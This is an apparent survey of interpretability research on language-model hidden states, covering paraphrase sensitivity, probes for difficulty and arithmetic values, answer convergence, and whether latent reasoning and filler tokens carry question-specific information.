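A model's answer may change when a question is paraphrased, even though the correct answer stays the same. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) altered 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and changed how numbers were written in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table shows how often a model solved the original but not the altered version, and how many of 60 such failures the researchers could repair by patching in hidden states from the original.

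| Model | Failures after changing names | Failures after changing number format | Repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

These rates are surprisingly high for such small changes. They count only changes from right to wrong, so they don't measure how far overall accuracy fell.

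To follow the effect through the network, Han and colleagues applied the model's output step to the hidden state at every layer, which gives a provisional prediction of the next token. They compared these predictions for the two versions of each problem. When the answer changed from right to wrong, the top predictions first differed about two layers earlier than in the other problems. In Mistral-7B, the divergence between the two versions' predictions was 1.7 times as large for these problems as for the others at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer.

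A hidden state can move a long way without changing the prediction, so divergence between predictions is not the same as distance between hidden states. Han and colleagues' results show that the effect of a harmless edit can grow from layer to layer. But they made no edits that should change the answer, so their results don't show whether such edits have a larger or smaller effect than harmless ones.

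Changing a question's emotional tone can move hidden states further than neutral rewording does. For *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 maths and science questions in six emotional tones, such as anger and joy, while keeping the numbers and relationships the same. In four model architectures, the emotional versions moved the final-layer state three to four times as far from the original, in cosine distance, as neutral rewordings did.

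Across 18 models, accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points on the emotional versions, while neutral paraphrases caused no such drop. Rewriting the emotional versions in neutral language recovered most of the lost accuracy. The large movement therefore reduced accuracy somewhat, but far less than one would expect if distance from the original state determined whether the model could still answer the question correctly. Much of the movement may reflect tone and be similar for every angry question, like the shared movement that Shi and colleagues removed.

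*Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares harmful paraphrases, which led to a wrong answer, with harmless ones, which didn't. It measures the distance between the hidden states of the original question and the paraphrase in layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B, with and without the model's answer added to each text. Adding the answers mostly increased the distance for harmful paraphrases and reduced it or left it about the same for harmless ones. This is unsurprising, because only the harmful paraphrases changed the model's answer.

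How far a hidden state moves may also depend on whether the model saw the question in training. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) studied three models trained to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. They blanked out key information in each problem and compared how far its hidden state moved with the movement for similar problems. They also reworded the blanked versions. The states for problems from the training data moved more than those for new problems when information was removed, and tended to vary less when the blanked versions were reworded.

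The 30 training problems for each model and the 30 new ones came from different sources, so training may not explain the whole difference. If it explains part of it, tests on well-known benchmark questions could overstate how well a model separates meaning from wording on new questions.

### Direction matters as well as distance

A hidden state can move a long way without affecting the answer, because the answer depends on only some directions. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and its margin m is the score of the right option minus the score of the wrong one. Near the output, a shift δ in the hidden state changes the margin by approximately

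Δm = g · δ

where g is the direction in which the margin rises fastest. In two dimensions, let m = 2 and g = (0, 1). The shift (10, 0) has a length of 10 but leaves the margin at 2. The shift (0, −3) is less than a third as long, but it lowers the margin to −1 and changes the answer.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, give a general version of this argument. Let δₐ be the difference between the states of the original and the reworded question at one layer, and let δ_b be the difference at a later layer. The later difference consists of a part along the old direction and a part r at right angles to it:

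δ_b = (1 + q) δₐ + r

The final difference has squared length (1 + q)²‖δₐ‖² + ‖r‖². Reversing r leaves this length unchanged but flips the sign of any contribution r makes to the margin. Two rewordings can therefore start with the same difference and end with differences of equal size, while one favours the right answer and the other the wrong one.

How far a hidden state moves still helps to predict failures. Hu and colleagues rewrote 500 MMLU questions in six ways, such as adding irrelevant information. Among questions the model had originally answered correctly, about 8% of the rewrites led to a wrong answer in Qwen3-32B and 7% in Gemma 4 31B. The researchers predicted these failures from the margin on the original question, the distance between the hidden states for the original and rewritten questions at one layer, and how much that distance grew over the next few layers. On questions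 and kinds of rewriting that the predictor had not seen, the AUC was 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma. These scores may be slightly too high, since the researchers had chosen the layers using the same collection of questions.

In Qwen, the original margin alone gave an AUC of 0.869, so whether a rewrite causes an error depends largely on how narrowly the model preferred the right answer before the rewrite. When Hu and colleagues applied the simple formula for Δm halfway through the network, the AUC was only 0.683, because the later layers change the shift before it reaches the output.

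The researchers tested whether the direction of a shift matters, using a new set of 250 questions on reading and logic. In 27 cases, a rewrite had made Qwen's answer wrong. For these, they shifted the output of layer 54's attention step at the final prompt position from its value for the rewrite towards its value for the original question. This corrected 13 of the 27 errors, while 108 attempts with shifts of the same size in random directions corrected none. An earlier test with a different selection rule had shown no clear benefit overall, so the effect may be limited to certain cases.

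The original question's state leads to the right answer, so a shift towards it might work only by pushing the model towards the correct letter. Hu and colleagues tested this by presenting the options in four different orders and using directions from other questions with the same answer letter. The question's own direction corrected 16 of 37 errors, compared with 10 of 148 attempts using directions from other questions and none of 148 using random directions. The letter can therefore explain only a small part of the effect.

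Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in this experiment, 28 did so in only one of the four option orders, and none did so in all four. Each rewrite had the same wording in every order, so the model misunderstanding the new wording can't be the only cause of the errors. The order of the options also affects whether a rewrite causes an error.

The kind of edit also matters when its size is held constant. *AgentDiff* (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and compared edits to a prompt's meaningful wording with edits to its presentation. Wording edits changed the agent's final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation edits of similar size. Wording edits also changed the answer more often when the researchers measured size by how far the edit moved the prompt's embedding.

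## What can be read out about an individual question

Hidden states contain information about a question at several levels of detail. A question shares its difficulty with many others, but the two numbers in an addition identify it almost uniquely. Picking out one question from 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Knowing whether it is in the easier or harder half gives only one bit, so even a perfect probe for that distinction would leave 500 possible questions.

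### Difficulty and likely success

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on hidden states from 60 models to predict how hard a question is. The hidden states came from the tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer. On questions from the AMC, a group of American school maths competitions, the best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order of difficulty, using layer 38 of a 70-billion-parameter model. The best scores were 0.81 for programming problems from Codeforces (layer 42) and 0.58 for GSM8K (layer 35). GSM8K's score may be low partly because its labels reflect how often language models solve each problem, whereas the other two sets use human results.

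Each probe ranked questions within one dataset, so differences between datasets can't explain these scores, but differences in wording still could. To test how well wording alone predicts the scores' targets, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with a regression on the words in each question. Both methods predict two targets for the same AMC questions, the difficulty for human students and the share of the model's own attempts that succeed. The table gives rank correlations for a Qwen maths model and for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort.

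| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, hidden state | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own success, hidden state | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's own success, words only | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The words of a question alone predict its difficulty for humans well, and using the hidden states improves the prediction by 0.09 to 0.15. The model's own success is harder to predict, especially when the model reasons at length. The labels may be part of the reason, because GPT-OSS made only five attempts per question. If it solves most questions nearly every time, their success rates differ too little for a probe to rank them well.

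When the linear probe only had to predict whether GPT-OSS would get a maths question right, its AUC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. A small neural network still reached 0.76, so the information may remain in a form that a linear probe can't read. A crude baseline sometimes did better than the linear probe. For single attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length gave an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe.

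Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used a stronger text-only baseline in *Knowing Before Saying*. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve maths problems with written reasoning, then trained small neural networks to predict success from the hidden state at the final prompt position. The model had solved exactly half the problems in each dataset, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For Llama, the networks reached 60.0% on algebra questions, 69.1% on Chinese school exams and 76.4% on olympiad problems. BERT, an older language model that received only the text, reached 53.5%, 66.2% and 69.1%. Llama's layers 14 and 16 were among the five most predictive for all three datasets.

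For Mistral, the lead over BERT was between 1.6 and 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 test questions per dataset, a lead of 1.6 points could be due to chance. Even the larger leads hold only within a dataset, and most of the correctness probes Azizian and colleagues tested failed on other datasets.

None of these scores shows that a model uses its own estimate of success. Lugoloobi and colleagues used such probes to send each question to a cheap model that was likely to solve it, which cut costs on one maths benchmark by about 70% without losing accuracy. But the researchers, not the models, were using the estimates. They also found that GPT-OSS reasons for longer on questions that people find hard, even when it solves them reliably. The model could be setting its effort by human difficulty, or it could just be writing out every step, since harder questions may need more steps.

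Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the probe's direction and found that this affected its accuracy. Shifting the states towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, and shifting them towards "hard" mostly lowered it. But steering towards "easy" also made the model write shorter answers with more program code. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached its output limit, while the steered model found the right answer. The gain in accuracy may come from preventing such breakdowns, in which case it has little to do with how the model represents difficulty.

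### Finding the step where reasoning fails

A more specific property of a question is where the model's reasoning about it goes wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues looked for this point in the hidden states of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These states arise during the reasoning, so they could contain more information than the states before an answer.

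The researchers cut each wrong solution into steps and had the model continue from various points several times. If the chance of success was above 10% at first but dropped below that level for good at some step, they labelled that step as the point of failure. They then compared probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps L:

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded

For example, with f = 0.7, the rule picks step 14 in a 21-step solution. The researchers fitted f on other problems. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the point of failure.

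In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find the point of failure did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs. The average of five such probes did beat it, but only under one of two ways of weighting the training data. The one kind of probe tested in the larger model did worse than the rule in all five runs. Failures typically come about 70% to 75% of the way through, which is why such a simple rule works at all.

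This is weak evidence that the information is missing. The researchers estimated the chance of success from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, so many labels may be off by a few steps. Their stored states were also slightly misplaced, so in about half of the solutions the state for the last step came from an earlier step.

The probe was better at predicting whether the final answer was correct, with an AUC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead in both models was below the 0.05 minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance.

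They also found that the design of a probe can reverse its result. One probe usually gave higher scores to solutions with a point of failure than to wrong solutions that remained recoverable throughout (AUC 0.76). A probe trained differently on the same layers tended to rank them in the opposite order (AUC 0.40). A probe's ranking therefore can't be taken as the model's own assessment of its reasoning.

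### Numbers in a single question

The numbers in a question distinguish it from other questions much more finely than its difficulty does. A number's value is already available in the vector that the model looks up for its token, before any layer has processed it. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied models that have one token for every integer from 0 to 999. They trained a probe on most of these vectors and tested it on the rest, so it couldn't memorise which vector belonged to which number. A probe built around sine and cosine waves recovered the exact value almost every time in most models. OLMo 2 32B was an exception, although it is good at arithmetic.

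To test whether a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model uses the pattern, the researchers adjusted its vectors for the four numbers that the probe had misread (0, 4, 977 and 999). The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is evidence that the model uses the pattern, though a test of four numbers is very small.

To separate questions, it matters more whether the numbers reach the final prompt position. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) examined the state at the equals sign in sums such as "327+471=", using the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B. At layer 5, small neural networks could read each of the six digits from this state with 88.3% to 100% accuracy. If their errors were independent, they would get all six digits right in about 78% of the sums. Even at this early layer, the state would therefore often identify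 the exact question among the roughly 320,000 such sums with a result below 1,000.

Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B can add without having the numbers at the final position in early layers. Gemma copies the digits there early, whether or not this is necessary. The probe results alone don't show that Gemma uses these early copies.

The result of the sum becomes readable in much later layers. Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict its first digit on 800 sums, half of which the model had got wrong. In the last four or five layers, probes identified the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Other probes identified the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the model often wrote a different one.

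The shape of the probe made a large difference. A regression that predicts the digit as a single number along a line performed poorly in every layer. A probe that projects the state onto a plane and reads the digit from an angle θ did well:

digit = 10 θ / 2π

In this arrangement the digits lie on a circle, with 9 next to 0, which a single straight scale can't represent. A linear classifier with a separate score for each digit also worked. Someone who tried only the regression might have concluded that the digit was absent.

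A probe that finds the correct digit might be doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues argue that it isn't, because probes can read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 but can't find the result until much later layers. Their evidence makes it unlikely that the probe does the addition, though a probe might be able to add numbers in the form they take in late layers and not in early ones. They themselves suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

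This information was not enough to determine the model's output in the sums it got wrong, but it helped the researchers predict errors. They could tell whether the model's first digit would be right, with over 90% accuracy in late layers, by comparing the two predicted digits or by training a network on errors directly. Probes trained on plain sums also detected errors in the steps of word problems with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers had the model redo the steps a probe had flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without making any correct ones wrong.

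### When the value of a variable becomes readable

A question with several steps has intermediate values that the prompt doesn't contain. In "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", the model has to compute B = 5 before it can find A. Two versions of one study tested when these values become readable and reached opposite conclusions.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, reported that linear probes could read B almost perfectly before the model began its written reasoning. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, ensured that no expression, such as "2 + 3", appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the best accuracy at any position and layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

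| Value | Before reasoning, 2024 version | Before reasoning, no shared expressions | During reasoning, no shared expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (one step) | 99.7% | 50.5% | 100% |
| A (two steps) | 54.7% | 17.9% | 97.4% |

The new control probably explains most of the drop. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two single digits have a single-digit result, and the probes were trained on 10,000 problems. A probe could therefore learn to match a state containing a 2, a plus sign and a 3 with the label 5, even if the model had not done the addition. The 50.5% accuracy is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the early states may contain a rough version of the result.

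As the model wrote out its reasoning, each value became readable around the point where the model was about to write it. In the three-step problems, the probes' accuracy for each variable first passed 90% in the equation that states its value.

Both versions also used activation patching. In the earlier one, the researchers changed the last number in B's equation and inserted the resulting hidden states from that part of the prompt into a run on the original problem. The final answer always changed to match the new equation. But the inserted states also contained the changed number, so the model may have copied it into its written reasoning and done the addition there. When the researchers forced the model to keep its original written reasoning, the answer never changed.

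The later version kept the surrounding text fixed. Replacing the hidden states at "B = 2 + 3" in the prompt had almost no effect on whether Qwen2.5-7B wrote 5, but replacing those at the same equation in the written reasoning did have an effect. In this setting, Qwen uses the values it computes while writing and makes little use of what a probe can read beforehand. The prompt had a weak influence in some other model families.

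### Features of a long problem

Longer problems have features that no single token contains. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, studied five models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on problems such as packing items into bins and colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours. They gave the models the full description of each instance, such as a list of every connection in a graph. They then trained probes on the final layer to predict features such as the number of connections or the average item weight.

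The hidden states contained part of this information even when the models couldn't report it on request. A classifier using the states could also predict which of several algorithms would solve an instance best, about as well as one using features designed by experts.

Da Ros and colleagues warn that a probe may rely on something that is only correlated with a feature. For instance, a graph with more connections has a longer description, so a probe for the number of connections might be measuring length. The algorithm choice result has the same weakness, and in both cases an external classifier uses the information. The results therefore show that the hidden states contain information about the instance, but not whether the model has computed the feature or would use it to solve the problem.

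### States that converge on an answer

Towards the end of the network, the hidden state at the final prompt position has to determine what the model writes next, so the states for questions with the same answer move closer together. Rana studied this with 2,256 facts that share 62 answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions whose nearest centre matched the model's answer rose sharply between layers 14 and 15, to most of the questions, and later peaked at 94%. This jump came 47% of the way through the model, and the other three models had a similar one at 62% to 71% of their depth.

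The wording of the questions can't explain this. A control that used only the spelling of each question identified the answer in 11% to 18% of cases. Centres built from plainly worded questions worked just as well on reworded ones. Removing the directions that the model uses to output the names of the answers made no difference, although the states might still reflect, in some other form, a plan to say a certain word.

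Each group also includes different types of question. "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" belongs with questions about the country of a town or a film when their answer is also Argentina. When Rana built each country's centre from only one of these types and tested it on the others, the centres still identified the answer 91% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

Grouping by answer is finer than grouping by task, because two citizenship questions with different answers end up in different groups. But with 2,256 facts and only 62 answers, each group still contains about 36 facts on average. Knowing the answer gives at most about 6 bits of information, while identifying the fact takes about 11. The remaining information may still be in the hidden states, but these measurements don't test for it.

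The jump was much smaller for sports (7 to 19 percentage points) than for the other kinds of answer (41 to 52). Sports are the only answers that aren't names, and they all come from one type of question, so the reason is unclear. The jump might also be different for open-ended answers.

In Rana's experiments, shifting states late in the network corrected most wrong answers, which is evidence that the model uses a state's position relative to these centres. Shifting a state towards the centre of a randomly chosen third answer also made the model give that answer in 82% to 95% of cases. The size of the shift doesn't fully explain why early shifts fail. In Llama-3.2-1B, a shift of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the layer of the jump, while even a shift of 44% corrected no more than 4% at earlier layers.

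A state can also contain information about answers the model doesn't give. Some of the models' wrong answers were near misses, meaning that the model chose the right answer once it saw four options. For these, the correct answer's centre was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state at the layer of the jump. For other errors, it typically ranked between fourth and eighth. Two questions with the same wrong answer can therefore differ in how close the model came to the right one. Rana didn't test whether the model uses this ranking.

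When an answer appears in the hidden state probably depends on how much work it takes. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models explain their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. Probes on the prompt's hidden states predicted the eventual choice better than chance, mostly in later layers, even on a dataset they weren't trained on. Qwen, however, was found to compute A and B only as it writes. The results may differ because the arithmetic problems given to Qwen need several steps, while the multiple-choice questions were about common sense and social situations, which a model can often answer from memory. The probe results show that information about the choice is present before the reasoning starts, but not that this information determines the choice.

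### Putting a hidden state into words

A probe can find only the property it was trained to find. Other methods have a language model describe a hidden state in words. Rana lists one such method, Patchscopes, among the tools that read richer content from a single state. Patchscopes copies the state into a second run of a model, at a placeholder in a prompt designed to elicit a description, and the model continues the text. In principle, this could reveal details that nobody thought to look for.

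A correct description may include details that the state may not contain, because the describing model has knowledge of its own. Suppose it receives the late-layer state for the question about Aníbal Ponce and writes "a question about the nationality of an Argentine writer". If the state contains only the answer, Argentina, and the fact that the question asks for a citizenship, the model could have added "writer" as a plausible guess.

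A fair test would compare the describing model's answers when it is given the hidden state with its answers when it is given only the type of question and the answer, and count only the details it gets right more often with the state. Arithmetic suits this test because background knowledge hardly helps. If the state for "327+471=" contained only the task and the result, 798, the describing model would have to choose among 599 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers with that sum. If it consistently named 327 and 471, that would be strong evidence that the state contains them.

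Badger tried to reconstruct texts from a single hidden state. For long texts, the result was hardly better than for an untrained transformer, which shows why such a baseline is needed. Even for short texts, most of the reconstructed tokens were wrong. A fluent description can hide such errors, because a language model fills gaps with likely words.

Asking the model about its own prompt has similar problems, even though the model can then use every position and not just one state. When Da Ros and colleagues asked for features of an instance, the Llama models always gave a number, which was sometimes wrong. The GPT-OSS models often declined to answer, and almost always did so for some of the features that require the most calculation. A number from Llama is therefore poor evidence that the model has computed the feature.

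A model can give a poor answer even when its hidden states contain the information. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their responses before writing them. Probes on the hidden states predicted the length well, but the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with it, and most fine-tuned models' estimates were only slightly better.

An accurate description of a hidden state shows only that the state contains the information described. If the same model produced both the state and the description, the description also shows that the model can use this information when prompted for it. Finding out whether the model used it while answering the original question requires a separate test, such as activation patching.

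## Hidden states at positions that carry no words of the question

The hidden state at the token "25" reflects the number 25 from the start. At a position that carries no words of the question, any information about the question must have come from other positions. The equals sign in "17 + 25 =" is such a position, but the model has to start its answer there. Latent reasoning tokens and filler tokens are a stricter test because the model doesn't have to answer at those positions.

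Normally a model chooses a word from its last-layer hidden state, and that word's vector becomes the next input. A latent reasoning model skips the word and feeds the state itself back in:

next input = h(L, t)

Here L is the last layer and t is the current position. Some systems transform the state first. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model repeats this for several steps without putting them into words, then returns to text to write its answer.

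Filler tokens are ordinary text without content, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots have the same input vectors for every question, so only attention can make their hidden states differ between questions.

With both kinds of token, the model can usually attend to the question itself while answering, so it can be correct even if the hidden states at these positions contain no information about the question.

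### Visual models with nearly identical latent tokens

Some models that process both images and text use latent tokens as a kind of mental picture, such as an enlarged part of a photo. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) tested two such models, Monet and LVR, on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and a third, Mirage, on route-planning puzzles. Latent tokens at the same step had a high cosine similarity across questions, and the similarity increased with each step. Hidden states from when the models were writing text were much less alike, so a high baseline similarity between any two states doesn't explain the result.

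The latent tokens for questions from different benchmarks were also nearly identical, so they had lost information about the type of task as well as the question. This differs from the convergence that Barbero and colleagues proved for long prompts, which concerns sequences that are almost the same to begin with.

Li and colleagues then replaced all of Monet's latent tokens, at every step and for every question, with one fixed vector. Accuracy on V*, a test about small details in large photos, rose from 82.7% to 83.3%. It fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

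Setting the tokens of one version of Mirage to almost zero cut accuracy from 77.0% to 35.5% because the model began to repeat itself. Replacing the tokens with random noise of the same mean and spread lowered accuracy only to 76.2%. The near-zero vectors probably disrupted the model because they were unlike anything in its training, so the drop to 35.5% isn't evidence that the original tokens contained useful information.

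In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (May 2026), Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues reported similar results for four models, including Monet and LVR. The average cosine similarity between tokens for different questions was 0.82 to 0.98. They also used the correct helper image to compute the tokens that each model should have produced for 300 questions, then checked which of these 300 targets was closest to the token the model did produce. The closest target was the right one in 0.3% to 3.3% of cases, compared with 0.3% for guessing, so even the best model's tokens contained very little information about the question.

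The models also made little use of their latent tokens. Viveiros and colleagues replaced them with zeros, with noise or with tokens from an unrelated image, or left them out. For every model and both main benchmarks, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within two points of its usual level. Supplying the correct tokens hardly helped either, so poor latent tokens can't be the only problem. One version of the model LanteRn scored 83% with its own tokens, 83% with the correct ones and 82% with those from an unrelated image.

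Even tokens that vary with the question may have little effect on the answer. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose tokens had an average similarity of 0.68 across questions, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for two other methods. They swapped tokens between questions, sometimes between two about the same image. Across the methods they tested, the model gave the other question's answer in only 5.3% to 12.7% of cases.

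Guo and colleagues compare these figures with the 25% expected from guessing. But a model that was unaffected by the swap and usually answered its own question correctly would also produce figures well below 25%, so the swap may still have a small effect. The swap test in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) has a better baseline, a sham swap that puts the model's own tokens back in.

The special markers before and after the latent tokens may matter more than the tokens. Guo and colleagues took the questions that a model solved with latent tokens but not without them, and retested the model on these questions with only the two markers. In most versions of two of the three methods, the model still solved 78% to 100% of them.

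### Tokens that must be present but can come from another question

In October 2026, Wei, Jiang and colleagues reported in *CALR* a result closer to the pattern in which hidden states carry information about the task but not the individual question. They tested RoT, a method that trains latent tokens to resemble images of written solutions, on school maths problems. RoT solved 43% of the problems with its own tokens and 1% without any. But it still solved 42% with the tokens from a different problem, and 43% when every problem received the same constant tokens. Its accuracy therefore depended on having tokens in those positions, but not on whether they carried information about the particular problem.

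All the problems were of one broad type, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tokens represented the task. They may have been a general signal to start answering. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that RoT is insensitive to the content of its tokens. Replacing them with tokens from inputs designed to mislead the model lowered its accuracy only from 24.33% to 23.67%.

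Text-only models can behave similarly. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2025) tested Coconut, which gradually replaces written reasoning with latent tokens during training. In four models, swapping the latent tokens between MMLU questions changed accuracy by no more than 3.4 points, whereas swapping written reasoning lowered it by at least 19 points. The latent tokens did have some influence, since swapping them changed 8% to 23% of individual answers. But the models had been trained on artificial logic puzzles, so they may never have learned to use latent tokens for exam questions.

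### Swaps that transfer the other question's answer

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found much stronger effects in a three-layer transformer trained on sequential arithmetic. They used CODI, a method that trains a model's state just before the answer to match the state it has after written reasoning. A question consists of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The model has to compute

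s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1

and keep only the remainder after division by 50 each time. For 6, 9 and 7, the intermediate result is 55, which becomes 5, and the answer is 5 × 7 + 1 = 36. For 4, 3 and 7, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 92, which becomes 42.

The model takes six latent steps between the question and the answer. Liang and Pan paired questions that, like these two, had the same last number but different intermediate results. They then replaced one question's hidden state at a single position with the other's. The table shows how often the model gave the other question's answer.

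| Position of the swap | Other question's answer |
|---|---|
| Marker before the latent tokens | 90.1% |
| Latent token 1 | 80.1% |
| Latent token 2 | 71.5% |
| Latent token 5 | 0.5% |
| Latent token 6 | 0% |

The marker and the latent tokens carry no words of the question, so information specific to the question had reached these positions, and the model used it.

Linear probes could read the intermediate result at all six tokens, so the late tokens contained it too. A swap at the fifth token probably fails because the model can still attend to the original result at earlier tokens. Liang and Pan took questions that the unmodified model had answered correctly and let the answer position attend to only one of the six tokens. The model still got 97% right using the second token, 47% using the fifth and 28% using the sixth.

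The latent tokens did not carry the whole question. The last number reached the answer position directly, and probes could barely decode it from the latent tokens. The questions "6, 9, 7" and "4, 1, 7" have the same intermediate result, 5, so the model could give them identical latent tokens and still answer both correctly. Liang and Pan didn't test whether the model does this.

In longer problems, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier information a model needs to keep. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 turns the 50 possible values into just five (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so most of what came before no longer matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values in this way. If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no multiplier merges values, and the answer depends on the whole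 sequence. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped sharply and the last intermediate result was no longer readable in the latent tokens.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tests a much smaller change to the question, altering one number to create a "twin" with a different answer. The model then receives the twin's latent tokens along with the original question. Among pairs where the model had answered both questions correctly, it gave the twin's answer in 91% of cases for one version of the model and 76% for another. Changing one number was therefore enough to change the latent tokens in a way that affected the model's answer. The rates were lower when the test included pairs the model had not answered correctly, because harder twins often led to wrong latent tokens.

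### Intermediate values in rows of dots

Filler tokens can carry information about a question even in models not specially trained to use them. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Adding dots, counting sequences or the alphabet after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on sums with one remembered fact. On sums of two facts, accuracy rose only three points. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because it comes too early to draw on the question.

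One question was "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to recall 74 and 6 before it can find 80. Brauer and colleagues applied the model's output step to the hidden states at the dots to see which numbers could be read from them. On questions of this kind, the first number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing.

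To recover such values without knowing them in advance, the researchers subtracted the average prediction across all questions, then combined the results from many layers and all filler positions into a list of 50 tokens. They had a second language model guess the hidden values from this list, without seeing the question or the answer. For questions that DeepSeek had answered correctly, the second model identified both numbers in 82.3% of cases. Both were among the top two numbers on the list in only 35.2% of cases.

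The second model's own knowledge may explain part of this difference. When the researchers replaced the true numbers in the list with random ones, the model still identified both in 39.2% of cases, probably by recognising the names of elements. This hardly matters for telling questions apart, because a name like "tungsten" is also specific to the question.

The systems of equations used meaningless variable names and random numbers, so background knowledge couldn't help. In DeepSeek, an intermediate value from the calculation was still among the top two numbers in 82.1% of cases.

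Brauer and colleagues also replaced the stored information that attention reads at one question's dots with that from another question's dots. The two questions added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in DeepSeek's ranking of possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, and in 6.4% for the systems of equations. The model used what was stored at the dots, but its attention could still read the question directly, which may explain why it rarely gave the other question's answer.

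The effect also depended on which positions were transplanted. In sums of two facts, transplanting all the hidden states at 50 dots moved the other question's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable moved it up by 65, while transplanting the rest moved it up by only 12. The transplants are therefore unlikely to have worked just by disturbing the model.

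### Why some systems carry the question and others do not

Models seem more likely to use latent tokens when they can't easily solve the task without them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* compared school maths problems with logic puzzles in which the model follows links through a graph. The table shows the accuracy of several versions of GPT-2 with their extra tokens and after the researchers removed them.

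| Training method | Logic, with tokens | Logic, without | Maths, with tokens | Maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed placeholder tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Removing the latent tokens made almost no difference on the logic puzzles for most models, but lowered accuracy on maths for all except one. RoT also failed without its tokens, but it didn't need the right ones. A better test in the same paper inserted the original question's latent tokens into a run on a different question. On maths, this moved the output of both Coconut models and CODI strongly back towards the original answer, but it had no such effect on the logic puzzles.

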